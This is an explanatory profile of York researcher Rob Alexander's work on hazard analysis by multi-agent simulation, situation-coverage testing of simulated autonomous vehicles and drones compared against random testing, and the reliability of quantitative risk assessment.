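# Rob Alexander on safety assurance and simulation testing of autonomous AI systems

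## Alexander's career and his doctoral work on finding hazards by simulation

Rob Alexander is a senior lecturer in computer science at the University of York, in England, who works on the safety of autonomous systems such as robots, drones and driverless cars. His staff page lists three interests: analysing and testing the safety of autonomous robots and groups of interacting software agents, finding hazards by simulation, and evaluating safety engineering methods empirically. He took his first degree at Keele in 2001 and his doctorate at York. The staff page dates the doctorate to 2008, while Alexander's own page dates the thesis, *Using Simulation for Systems of Systems Hazard Analysis*, to September 2007. His publications begin in 2004 with a conference paper on how systems of systems fail, and later ones cover drone collision avoidance, software testing, security and the reliability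 of risk estimates. The White Rose repository's listing, *Items where authors include "Alexander, Rob"*, runs to 2025, with papers on explaining the behaviour of neural networks and on the safety of a drone in a mine. He wrote nearly all of this work with others, in the early years usually with Tim Kelly, a York specialist in safety arguments.

### Hazards, safety cases and assurance

If a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian on a city pavement, that is an accident. A hazard is a state of the robot from which an accident can follow, such as moving towards a crossing with failed brakes. The robot may be in that state for an hour and hurt nobody. Alexander, the hospital doctor Ruth Alexander-Bown and Kelly give the standard account in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*, their chapter in Stepney, Polack and Welch's *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and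 Simulation*. They take their definition of a hazard from a British military standard, Def Stan 00-56, and stress that hazards are partly a convenience that engineers impose on a system to group a huge number of possible accidents and causes into a manageable list.

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such states and their causes, normally before anyone uses the system. For each hazard, the engineers estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be, which together make up the risk. If the risk is too high, they add a safety requirement, such as a second brake that engages when the first stops responding. The developer then writes a safety case, which an independent assessor accepts or rejects. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, such as on particular pavements at a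 particular speed with no ice.

All this work should produce assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is safe. A robot can be safe without anyone being able to show it, and Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly think this is especially likely with novel technology.

A safety case must include a claim that its list of hazards is complete enough, even though nobody expects the case to be a proof. This claim is hard to argue for because it concerns hazards nobody has thought of. If the list lacks a serious hazard, the estimate of total risk may be badly wrong, however careful the rest of the work is.

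### Why manual analysis struggles with systems of systems

Engineers have mostly searched for hazards by reasoning about them. As late as 2022, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues) described a practice that still relied mainly on human reasoning, past experience, checklists and spreadsheets, and was becoming less suitable for complex systems.

The 2008 chapter gives a small example of the limits. Its three well-qualified writers, two safety academics and a doctor, brainstormed the dangers of artificial platelets, a proposed technology that a medic would inject to speed up clotting. They listed eight accident scenarios and seven hazards. One of the eight accidents was a usually fatal condition in which clots form in many vessels at once, but none of the seven hazards led to it. They pointed out this gap themselves, and the analysis was only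 a first pass.

Hazards are harder to find in systems of systems, which are sets of separately operated systems, such as aircraft, vehicles and command posts, that work together. The thesis's motivating examples were networked military units and air traffic control. In the chapter's example, a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. An analyst cannot predict what happens to the car by studying the aircraft alone, because the outcome depends on which other units are in range, what procedures are in force, when the mistake occurs relative to other patrols, and whether the people involved are relaxed or tense.

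Under some conditions, normal behaviour by every participant may be enough to cause an accident, even if nothing breaks. Alexander and his co-authors therefore focused on hazards that arise between participants. They set aside hazards confined to one participant, such as an engine failure that brings down an aircraft, because existing techniques handle those reasonably well. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) add that it is also hard to know in advance which of the many measurable features matter for safety.

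The problem persists. York's current guidance for autonomous systems includes, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a page on fleets of connected machines by Baumgart and Punnekkat, two specialists in Sweden. They find that System Theoretic Process Analysis, though potentially useful for complex systems, is essentially suited to static, monolithic ones. Alexander has also questioned the concept of a "system of systems", on which his thesis depends. In *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, Rae and Alexander (2011) observe that even "hazard" has no universally agreed definition and that no deterministic method exists for finding all of a system's hazards. On that view, a new method can be better or worse in practice, but not correct in the way an algorithm is.

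### The thesis method, step by step

The 2008 chapter summarises the doctoral method without naming it. The method starts with a description of the system, for example in MODAF, the Ministry of Defence's notation for showing how military units and equipment fit together. From this, the safety team identifies the accidents that worry them (two aircraft colliding, say), the missions or "vignettes" that the system will take part in, and the "deviations", or ways participants might depart from their intended behaviour.

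To find deviations, the engineers divide a generic agent into six parts and apply five guide words to each, which gives thirty prompts. The idea comes from older techniques such as HAZOP, in which a team goes through a chemical plant's process diagrams and asks what would happen with "more" flow, "no" flow and so on.

The team then turns the description into a multi-agent model, a program in which every aircraft, vehicle or command post is an agent with its own goals, plans and messages. This step can easily introduce errors, so the engineers recheck their list of accidents and deviations at each stage of modelling. They also follow an adapted version of Prometheus, an existing design process for agent software. Its tool checks that agents have the message types they need, but it cannot check that they send those messages in a permitted order.

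The next step is to choose which combinations of deviations to simulate. If each deviation is either present or absent, *n* deviations give 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for twenty deviations and over a billion for thirty. Running them all is infeasible except in toy problems, so the method assigns each deviation a probability and runs only the combinations whose joint probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from the nuclear industry and is 10⁻⁷ per year of operation, or roughly 10⁻¹¹ per hour. For example, if deviations are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a given hour, the simulator runs combinations of three, which have a probability of 10⁻⁹, but skips combinations of four, which have a probability of 10⁻¹².

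This concentrates computing time where accidents are most likely, but it makes the search depend on the probabilities that engineers supply. For example, a storm that blinds a camera and cuts a radio link makes the two failures far more likely to occur together than their separate rates would suggest. An engineer who multiplied those rates would underestimate the combined risk and could discard the most useful runs.

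Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly use machine learning to analyse the enormous logs from the surviving runs. Each run becomes one training example, with the deviations as inputs and the resulting accidents as outputs. A decision-tree algorithm then learns a sequence of simple questions that predicts the accidents from the deviations. They chose this algorithm because it handles yes-or-no inputs and because people can read the rules it produces, such as that loss of radio on aircraft 1 leads to a collision with aircraft 2. Since the engineers inserted the deviations themselves, such a rule is better evidence of causation than a correlation in accident records would be. However, the causation holds only inside the model, and Alexander and his colleagues write cautiously of "potential causal relationships".

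A rule of this kind leaves out how the accident came about. To explain that, the method uses a tracing tool from two other researchers, Lam and Barber. The tool starts from one event in a single run and uses a store of possible cause-and-effect links to trace back through what could have caused it, until it reaches the starting conditions or something external. In the chapter's example, a drone receives a report of an enemy unit, forms the goal of destroying it, selects an air-strike plan and drops a laser-guided bomb. If the "enemy" was a civilian car, the chain shows where a different procedure would have broken it. Engineers judge whether the accident is plausible, and may then change the whole system's configuration, the design of one participant or the operating rules.

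### What the case studies found

The 2006 paper illustrated the machine learning on a military system of systems. By 2008, Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly had applied the whole approach in two case studies, one purely hypothetical and one provided by industry. They found "some interesting hazards", but their summary gives no count and no comparison with a team working by hand on the same systems. They called the results promising and wanted to see them replicated in a real industrial or operational development.

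They also count the method as useful if it finds one hazard that other means did not, even if it turns up several more that prove unrealistic. That is a sensible standard for a search tool, though they concede that chasing false hazards could become too expensive. But checking whether a method has met the standard requires knowing what the other means would have found. The case studies are best read as showing that the steps fit together and produce something worth an engineer's attention, not that simulation is better than a good brainstorm.

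The approach has a clear technical advantage over model checking, which exhaustively explores a formal model, because it works with almost any kind of agent, including one controlled by a neural network. Alexander and Kelly published a journal version in *Safety Science* in January 2013. By then Alexander was working with Kester Clegg on automated searches for risk in air traffic sectors. He, Xueyi Zou and John McDermid later applied evolutionary search, which breeds new test cases from the most promising earlier ones, to collision avoidance between drones. His later idea of situation coverage, a measure of how much of a defined set of external situations the tests have reached, also relies on simulation.

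### Simulation as evidence

A simulated accident shows that the model contains a path from certain deviations to a collision. Someone who knows the real system can then check whether the same path exists there. The team loses some time if it doesn't, but if it does, they have found a hazard, and it hardly matters that the model was crude.

The 2008 chapter gives two separate reasons why a run of simulations without accidents is much weaker evidence. The analysis may have missed hazards that the model contains, for instance in combinations below the probability threshold. The model may also lack hazards that exist in the world. If nobody modelled a dog lead, a thousand accident-free runs of the parcel robot prove nothing about dog leads. More runs help only with the first problem. The chapter concludes that confidence in completeness can never come from observation alone and needs a theory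 of when it is reasonable to believe that an analysis is complete, though it does not offer such a theory.

They also worry that engineers who see a detailed model with attractive animation may believe hazards are absent when the simulation has merely failed to show any, and that a fluent explanation from the tracing tool may stop them looking for another cause. These are warnings rather than findings, but Alexander's later work with Andrew Rae also deals with the false confidence that safety activities can create.

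A simulation has to meet a higher standard in a safety case than in a hazard search. *Simulation and Prediction in Safety Case Evidence*, a conference paper by Alexander and Kelly from August 2008, addresses this subject, and the chapter of the same year includes a worked fragment. The fragment argues that artificial platelets will not harm the kidneys, using a low-level simulation alongside three other kinds of evidence: theory, examination of test animals and reports from clinical trials. The authors admit that engineers have no accepted way of combining such evidence, and they cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that an extra line of evidence can sometimes mislead. They also argue that a developer needs evidence only that the model predicts the properties on which safety depends, in the situations where the operator will allow the system to run, rather than an accurate model of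 everything.

In *Equivalence Arguments for Complex Systems Simulations*, Ghetiu, Alexander and colleagues (2009) adapted the safety case to argue that a model is good enough, and tried the approach on a simulation of plants. An existing C++ program by James Bown and fellow ecologists described each plant by twelve traits, such as how far it scatters its seeds, and followed 75 founding plants and their descendants for 50,000 simulated days on grids of up to 50 by 50 cells. It could not scale to several hectares and millions of plants, so the team rewrote it in occam-π, a language for programs with many parallel processes. They then had to show that the new version was as scientifically credible as the old one.

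They define the new program as an adequate equivalent of the old if both give the same results across the whole "range of concern", the set of input values for which the equivalence has to hold. "Same" means that, over many runs, a statistical test finds the two sets of results consistent with one distribution. The argument is that both programs represent the same science, that their algorithms and data structures correspond, and that they give the same results in the original experiments and in extreme cases. Laying it out this way exposed details that a general assurance would have hidden, such as the old program storing numbers in 64 bits and the new one in 32. The team doubted that this difference changed the results qualitatively but accepted that they might need tests to convince Bown, who was to judge the argument.

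Ghetiu and colleagues published the case study before it was finished, with the extreme cases still untested. The old program could not run large populations, so they could compare the two simulations directly only at small scale. For larger populations they had to rely on theoretical arguments, in which they had less confidence. The new simulation was therefore hardest to check at the scale for which they had built it, a problem that is not limited to plant simulations. Showing that the two simulations were equivalent would also not show that either was valid. Ghetiu, Polack and Bown followed up without Alexander in *Argument-driven Validation of Computer Simulations* (2010), which addresses the common criticism that simulation software can hide errors or flawed designs that bias its results.

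The University of York's present guidance, *2.7 Using simulation*, follows the same principle. Developers must demonstrate "in all cases" a sufficient correspondence between model and world, and what is sufficient depends on what they are modelling and why. A simulation for testing sensors has to reproduce raw sensor data and the effects of the environment in detail, but doesn't need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. A simulation for testing the parcel robot's brakes would presumably need the reverse. The thesis method is less strict about this correspondence because people examine each simulated accident before acting on it. If someone cites the absence of accidents as a reason to deploy the robot, there are no accidents to examine, so the argument depends on the demonstrated correspondence between model and world.

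The technique has since become common in a field that barely existed in 2007. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report on groups of AI agents built on large language models, describes simulation as "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" and suggests placing a malfunctioning agent among the others to see how errors spread, which amounts to a deviation in Alexander's sense. But Alexander had to write a model of every pilot and vehicle, whereas these tests put the real software agents into a virtual environment. The developer therefore doesn't have to show that a simulated agent behaves like the real one, but still has to justify the simulated world around it.

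## Situation coverage and the experiments that tested it

Testers have to choose which situations to run in a simulation, however faithful it is. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed guiding that choice with a measure of the same name. Testers list the kinds of external situation a robot may meet, then measure the proportion their tests have reached. Alexander and his colleagues have since compared coverage-guided testing with random testing three times, and coverage-guided testing has not yet shown a clear advantage.

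### What other coverage measures miss

Software testers have long measured code coverage, which in its simplest form means checking whether the tests have run every line of the program. To show why this is not enough for testing a robot, Alexander and colleagues imagine a courier robot that meets a pile-up blocking the road. The robot swerves onto a grass verge, where its software predicts that it can stop. But snow covers the grass, the wheels don't grip, and the robot slides towards a group of children with a sledge.

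Testers could run every line of this robot's software without finding the problem, because no line deals with snow. If the program distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, tests in those three conditions will run all of its code. Testing against the written requirements will also miss the problem if nobody wrote a requirement about snow. Scripted scenarios might include snow, but testers tend to write few scripts and explore each one narrowly, while much of the interesting behaviour begins when the robot has to cope with situations outside the script.

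Testers may also share the programmers' wrong assumptions, so their tests miss the faults those assumptions cause. Alexander and colleagues argue that this is less likely when testers define a space of situations and generate tests from it, because they are writing the tests indirectly. Someone still has to think of including a condition such as snow, but they hope that listing terrains, weather and road users will bring more cases to mind.

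Situation coverage spread slowly. A literature review, Tahir and Alexander's *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), found it in 6 of 26 publications, compared with 12 for requirements coverage and 8 for scenario coverage.

### Fifteen junctions and sixty boxes

The 2015 report works through an example with a simulated driverless car. A junction can have a road in any of four directions, which gives 2⁴ = 16 patterns, or 15 junction shapes without the empty one, from a dead end to a crossroads. The car must also deal with four types of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians. If the tests need only include each shape and each type of road user once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If they must include every type of road user at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60 combinations.

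Alexander and colleagues call the shorter list "probably not that useful". A car could satisfy it by meeting its only lorry at a dead end. The longer list requires tests that have some chance of exposing a particular bug. If the car's software ignores the length of lorries, the car may begin its turn just as a lorry begins to turn across it, and the lorry's back wheels will swing out into its path. A test with a lorry at that junction could expose this bug, but the bug also depends on the two vehicles' speeds, timing and directions of arrival. The sixty boxes record none of these, so a tester could tick them all without seeing the bug.

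Testing one situation from a box is enough only if every situation in that box would provoke the same failures, an assumption called the uniformity hypothesis. Alexander and colleagues consider a coverage measure of little value without a theory under which the hypothesis is at least roughly true for its boxes. Such a theory might draw on past problems with similar robots, an abstract model of how a robot works, or a step-by-step refinement of a description of the environment.

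It also matters when testers count a situation as covered. Before a run, they can check only that the map contains, for example, a crossroads and a lorry. During the run, they can wait until the car meets the lorry at the crossroads. Counting during the run is generally more powerful but harder to arrange, because the tester has to predict from the starting conditions what will happen.

Alexander and colleagues warn against relying on coverage alone. A computer that generates tests solely to increase coverage may produce a collection of easy runs. They compare their proposal with a code coverage measure that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires. They think the rationale for trusting that measure is "extremely flimsy", and that the standard can justify it only as part of a broader safety effort. They suggest that situation coverage may be most valuable as a check on tests chosen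 by other means. Still, they expected situation coverage to be a cost-effective way to find faults, and predicted that experiments would confirm this.

### Three comparisons with random testing

Hawkins and Alexander ran the first experiment in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019). Their simulated car had to reach a target on a small road network without hitting other cars, leaving the road or straying into the opposite lane. They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Each distance had six levels, giving 216 possible combinations, or cells. The coverage-guided method generated maps at random but ran only those whose cell was still empty. The random method ran every map it generated.

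The experimenters deliberately put seven faults, known as seeded faults, into the software to see whether each test method would find them. One fault halved the range at which the car could see road markings. With equal computing time, the coverage-guided method filled about 80% of the cells and the random method about 36%, yet both found all seven faults. On average, a coverage-guided map revealed 5.05 faults and a random map 4.50.

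Even that small advantage appears only when detections are counted per map. The coverage-guided maps tended to involve longer journeys, and only about 170 of them could be run in the time the random method took to run 218. Multiplying detections per map by the number of maps gives roughly 860 detections for coverage-guided testing and 980 for random testing. More than half of the per-map advantage came from two faults that matter only while the car is overtaking. A longer journey gives the car more chances to overtake, so a tester could get that part of the advantage by asking for longer journeys.

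In a further series of runs, Hawkins and Alexander varied the effort so that coverage ranged from 38% to 68%. Coverage correlated weakly with the percentage of runs that found a fault, accounting for about a sixth of the variation (r² of about 0.17).

In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Tahir and Alexander moved to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic camera images. Their car used one camera and a neural network to detect other vehicles. It approached a T-junction while a second car approached on one of 12 conflicting courses. Eight further factors, such as fog, road friction and standing water, each had six levels. Such factors form a many-dimensional set of situations, which Tahir and Alexander call a situation hyperspace. Here it has 12 × 6⁸ combinations, or about 20 million. The coverage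 method counted how often it had used each course and each level, and favoured those it had used least.

They ran each method 100 times without a seeded fault and 100 times with each of three faults in the car's vision software. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision, with the excess over the fault-free runs in brackets.

| Fault | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
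| Ignores another car unless 95% sure of it | 58 (+28) | 69 (+39) |
| Ignores cars away from the centre of the image | 51 (+21) | 54 (+24) |
| Reacts only to very close cars | 37 (+7) | 40 (+10) |

Random testing did better on every fault, but the differences are small for 100 runs. By a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 58 against 69 about one time in ten. Tahir and Alexander reasonably concluded that the two methods find faults about equally well.

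They claimed a different benefit for coverage, more reliable failure rates. Random generation tested some courses much more than others, and for some courses every run ended in a collision. They pointed out that a random method could, in principle, try one course once and split the other 99 runs among the remaining eleven.

The reasoning is sound, but even coverage is only a modest improvement over random selection. If a random generator picks the 12 courses with equal probability, each gets about eight runs, give or take three, and only about one set in fifty leaves at least one course with fewer than two runs. Even coverage also gives each course only about eight runs. If the car crashes in three of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate on that course runs from about 9% to 76%. These rates also don't measure how often the car would crash on real roads, which depends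 on how often each situation occurs there.

Tahir and Alexander also inferred the extra reliability from the even spread of tests. They did not repeat the whole exercise to check whether the rates held steady. A later replication provides a little evidence on this. In three sets of fault-free runs, the two methods produced about the same number of failures in two sets, and random testing produced many more in the third.

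The third comparison was that replication, Proma and Alexander's *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (2023). They kept Tahir's simulator and method but made each fault milder, because they suspected his had been too easy to find. The car normally treated a vehicle as real if its network's confidence reached 70%. Tahir's fault, for example, raised this threshold to 95%, and theirs raised it to 80%. They chose the new faults expecting coverage-guided testing to do better, but random testing again did better overall. With the mildest version of the third fault, coverage-guided testing produced 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. Proma and Alexander call this peculiar and suggest that the car's simple algorithm and single camera may explain it. It may also be noise, since a car that crashes in about 30 runs out of 100 will often crash in 27.

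### Why coverage did no better

The best-supported explanation is the poor quality of the cars. In the 2019 experiment, about a third of runs included an accident even with no fault seeded, and the CARLA car crashed in 30 runs out of 100. When a car crashes that often without a seeded fault, a tester cannot easily tell which crashes a seeded fault caused. Hawkins and Alexander ran each map once with each of their seven faults, so a map on which the unmodified car crashed could appear to reveal all seven. They had expected no map to reveal all seven, based on the argument for situation coverage, but about 27% of coverage-guided maps and 20% of random ones did.

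The background failures also limited which faults they could use. They had seeded 20 but kept only the seven that were easy to trigger, because the effects of the others would have been indistinguishable from the background failures. Random testing was therefore likely to find those seven. They concluded that coverage would probably help with mature, complex software and with faults that depend on several features of a situation at once.

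The 2023 experiment tested only part of that prediction. It used the same immature car, and a detection threshold of 80% instead of 95% makes a fault weaker without tying it to an unusual combination of circumstances. A fairer test would use a fault that appears only when, for example, a lorry turns left in fog on a wet road. None of the three experiments seeded such a fault.

Proma and Alexander also suggest adding dimensions, such as pedestrians, cyclists and different kinds of road. These would make the simulation more realistic, but the space already had 20 million combinations, so its size was not the problem. The method balanced each factor separately, much like the 19-box list that the 2015 report had dismissed. A random generator that gives six levels of fog equal chances will also almost certainly reach all six in 100 runs. The CARLA experiments therefore compared an even spread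 with a nearly even one, and adding factors would not change that unless the method also covered combinations of factors.

In all three experiments the testers counted coverage before the run, which the 2015 report described as the weaker method. Hawkins and Alexander chose the 2019 distances mostly because they were easy to implement, and many very different maps fit into one cell, so the uniformity hypothesis was unlikely to hold. The experiments are evidence against these particular measures more than against the idea. But the idea still needs a measure that works. If every negative result counts only against the measure, no experiment could count against situation coverage itself.

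### Searching for failures instead

Instead of trying to cover the space of situations, a tester can search directly for dangerous ones. Lesage and Alexander (2021) took this approach in *SASSI* with a robot arm that carries metal parts from a workbench to a welder while an operator works nearby. They began with System Theoretic Process Analysis, which identifies hazards and "unsafe control actions", such as moving the arm while something obstructs it. A monitor checked the simulation for three hazards and two unsafe actions, and scored how close each came to occurring. A hazard counted for ten points and an unsafe action for one, so the worst possible configuration scored 32. Evolutionary search then used the scores to choose new positions for the arm and the operator.

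Lesage and Alexander tried random selection and five versions of guided search, with 1,000 runs each, and the results were almost identical. Every method triggered all five events and covered 75% of the individual conditions that made them up and 54% to 55% of the pairs of conditions. Some pairs are impossible, because the operator can't stand at the bench and the welder at once. As before, the set-up was so hazardous that only one of the six methods found any configuration without a hazard or an unsafe action. Lesage and Alexander said that a fair comparison would need a safer set-up.

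The runs were still useful because they showed that some hazards occurred without any unsafe action, although Lesage and Alexander had supposed that unsafe actions would give early warning. For example, the operator could collide with a stationary arm, and the analysis had not treated the operator's movements as control actions. The runs also showed that the arm could reach outside its cell and hit the operator.

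Proma and Alexander later objected that SASSI is only "ostensibly" a situation coverage method, since a measure of safety problems guides its search. If such a search finds nothing, a safety case can hardly use the result to argue that the testing was thorough. They think this is probably true of any method that uses the severity of failures to guide its search. Alexander was criticising his own earlier paper, and the criticism seems right about the search. SASSI also measures coverage, by observing what happens during the run, but it doesn't use that measure to choose the next test.

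*Safety Validation of Sense and Avoid Algorithms using Simulation and Evolutionary Search*, by Zou, Alexander and McDermid, shows how effective evolutionary search can be when failures are rare. In 750,000 random encounters between two drones, there were nine collisions, all of one kind. When the researchers excluded that kind, another 750,000 random encounters produced no collisions, while one of three evolutionary searches found many. But these new collisions were nearly identical, and they weren't very interesting because the drones had started too close together.

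Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution*, then tested an algorithm meant to keep several drones at least 20 metres apart. Random testing found no breach in 500,000 encounters, but three of five evolutionary searches did, the simplest breach involving only four drones. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that evolutionary search finds faults well but gives no statistical confidence that none remain, whereas random testing can give that confidence if its situations match real traffic.

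These algorithms failed a few times in a million, whereas the simulated cars failed about one time in three. The contrast supports Hawkins and Alexander's view that a clever way of choosing tests helps only on mature software, but so far only for search, not for coverage. The University of York (2026) announced a preprint on a method that attempts both search and coverage. Language models write the test scenarios, and the system produces either close variants of the edge cases it has found or new situations.

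### A drone in a mine

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) returned to situation coverage in *SCALOFT*, using a simulated survey drone in an underground mine. They defined 32 situations from five yes-or-no factors: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks it, whether it passes close to a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. SCALOFT generates situations at random, records them on a grid, and checks for collisions and for failures to slow down near a person.

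Proma and colleagues used the guide words of HAZOP to choose faults less arbitrarily than earlier studies had, as Alexander's doctoral method did for deviations. For "late", they delayed the detection of a person by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down. For "unintended", they triggered a false collision alarm every 20 seconds, and the drone hit a wall. For "more", they enlarged the margin for deciding that the drone had reached its goal, and it crashed before the next waypoint. SCALOFT detected all three violations. The study had no random baseline, and coverage only recorded SCALOFT's progress because SCALOFT picks situations at random, so the result shows that the monitoring works but not that coverage helped.

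The same group has since shifted its focus from even coverage towards risk. *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz, Paterson and three others, including Alexander, 2026) ranks situations by risk so that testers can start with the riskiest. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The ranking uses fuzzy logic, in which a tunnel can count as partly narrow and partly wide. Because risk ratings now change gradually, many situations that sharp boundaries would label high-risk become medium-risk.

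*Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), which Alexander did not co-author, added the comparison with random testing that SCALOFT lacked. Proma made five faulty versions of the drone's flight software and ran each ten times in random situations and ten times in situations with a risk score above 0.7. The high-risk tests detected the fault in 48 of 50 runs (96%), and the random tests in 12 of 50 (24%). This is by far the largest advantage over random testing in this series of fault-seeding experiments, though random testing still found four of the five faults at least once.

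Some of the 48 detections may be crashes that would have happened without the seeded faults. The risk scores favour dark and narrow places, and in the SCALOFT tests the drone had already crashed in total darkness with no seeded fault. Proma does not report how often the unmodified software fails in the same high-risk situations, the check that Tahir and Alexander made with their 30 fault-free failures. The method also depends on experts knowing which situations are dangerous. Alexander and colleagues considered this kind of alternative to situation coverage in 2015, and argued that testers who could identify the difficult situations perfectly would already know roughly where the bugs were.

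## Whether risk estimates, expert judgement and safety activities reveal how safe a system is

Proma's risk scores and the probability threshold in Alexander's thesis both depend on people being able to judge in advance how likely an accident is. Between 2012 and 2020, Alexander co-wrote a series of papers questioning whether they can. Andrew Rae, who worked at York and later at Griffith University in Australia, is the first author of all of them. In *How safe is safe?*, Alexander (2013) told a mailing list of safety engineers about Rae, saying that the validity of numerical risk estimates was "one of his main interests".

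### A small fault tree

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) estimates the probability and severity of accidents numerically. A common technique, the fault tree, starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian if its camera misses them, or if its main brake and its backup brake both fail. The camera misses two pedestrians in a million, and each brake fails once in a thousand attempts to stop. If the brakes fail independently, the chance of losing both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Adding the camera's 2 × 10⁻⁶ gives 3 × 10⁻⁶, or three collisions in a million encounters.

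If the backup brake actually fails once in a hundred attempts, the total rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, four times the first estimate. Omitting a cause can produce a larger error. If both brakes depend on one battery that fails once in ten thousand attempts, the total is about 10⁻⁴, or 34 times the first estimate. More precise figures for the camera and the two brakes would not correct this error, because the tree omits the battery.

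*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes a real assessment that put the chance of a mechanical containment system failing when needed at 10⁻⁷². The analysts had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, and a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt would give that figure. But a single bad batch of bolts could weaken all twelve. Testing the system every second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10¹⁸ tests, far too few to confirm the estimate.

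In their experience, the most common flaw in probability calculations is wrongly assuming that events are independent. They also cite studies of chemical plants and construction projects that found significant gaps in the hazard lists. The analysts at the chemical plants were best at finding physical failures and worst at finding management and design problems.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who has analysed the risks of NASA's space shuttle, sees dependence between failures as a reason to use numbers. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), she points to the rule p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). An engineer who applies it to the robot has to estimate the chance that the backup brake fails when the main brake already has, and may then think of the battery. Calling each brake "reliable" doesn't require that estimate. This is an advantage of using numbers, but the engineer can still get the estimate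 wrong, as the analysts of the twelve bolts did.

### What would justify trust in the numbers

In *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment*, Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012) noted that regulators often ask the public to accept estimates of risk, which people cannot directly perceive. They worked out which properties quantitative risk assessment (QRA) needs from the ways engineers and regulators use its results, then asked what evidence could test those properties and whether anyone had it. They found that logical reasoning supports faith in QRA but empirical evidence does not, since tests are possible but good results are not available. This casts doubt on how much QRA contributes to safety, and on whether any benefit comes from the numbers rather than from searching systematically for sources of risk, though it doesn't show that industries using QRA are unsafe.

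The 2014 paper, which grew out of this one, turns the properties into three claims. The strongest is that the total risk figure is accurate enough to support correct decisions. A weaker claim is that QRA improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers. The weakest is that QRA does some good.

How accurate the total must be depends on the decision. If an aircraft system may have at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous faults per flight hour and the estimate is 8 × 10⁻⁷, an unsafe system could pass if the true rate is more than 25% above the estimate. Accident records can rarely confirm such a figure. Suppose a QRA predicts one accident in a million years for a plant, which then runs for forty years without one. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, the plant would still have had a 96% chance of running that long without an accident.

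Rae, Alexander and McDermid therefore examined whether different teams reach similar answers, which is easier to test. If they don't, most of them must be wrong. In several European benchmark exercises, teams used the same data about the same plant to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release. Their answers commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and sometimes by as much as a million. Rae and his co-authors found no study that contradicted these results, and concluded that the accuracy claim is false.

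That conclusion is sound for QRA as those teams practised it. But each team could choose its own methods, so a stricter procedure might have narrowed the spread. The exercises also mainly concerned chemical plants, so by themselves they don't show how much teams' estimates would differ in other industries, such as aviation or nuclear power.

Defenders of QRA can accept all this. In his 2004 defence, which Rae and colleagues discuss at length, George Apostolakis argued that analysts need numbers to rank scenarios, combine knowledge from different disciplines, help the people involved communicate, and show where more research would help. He chose not to defend the total figure. Paté-Cornell also treats a risk figure as an input to a decision. She holds that a probability can express what people currently know, even about an event that has never happened.

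The robot example supports this reply. Once the battery is in the tree, it accounts for about 97% of the risk. If the engineers have overestimated its failure rate tenfold, it still accounts for 77%, and they should still fix it first. An error that makes the total nearly useless therefore doesn't change which cause ranks first. However, the estimates can rank only the causes that somebody has put in the tree, and a team that drew the same tree without numbers might also have noticed the battery.

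Nobody has run that comparison under controlled conditions, so Rae and colleagues call the second claim plausible but unsupported. They largely dismiss the third, because QRA is too expensive to justify if it merely does some good. Still, they believe QRA done well probably helps people design safer systems, and they don't recommend replacing it with verbal assessments, which have many of the same flaws.

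### Grading an assessment

The 2014 paper offers a maturity model for judging the quality of a QRA. The model sorts 78 flaws into levels according to how badly they undermine an assessment. To reach a level, an assessment must be free of every flaw in the levels below it.

| Level | State of the assessment | What it must do to get there |
|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | Readers cannot reconstruct how the analysts did it | Nothing |
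| Two: invalid | Its flaws outweigh the uncertainty under study | Document its sources, scope, methods and results |
| Three: valid but inaccurate | Its flaws are about as large as that uncertainty | Use realistic data, include human, software, organisational and external causes, report its limits, and pass through peer review |
| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree because the science is unsettled | Justify its choice of data, treat dependent failures correctly, carry uncertainty through the calculation, and plan to check its assumptions |
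| Ω: ideal | No criticism or new research could upset it | Impossible in practice |

The robot's first fault tree would stay at Level Two no matter how good its brake data were, because it leaves out a path to the accident. An assessment that assumes too mild an environment would also stay at Level Two. The designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant allowed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, although modelling suggested that 15.7 metres was credible. The wave that caused the 2011 accident was 14 metres high.

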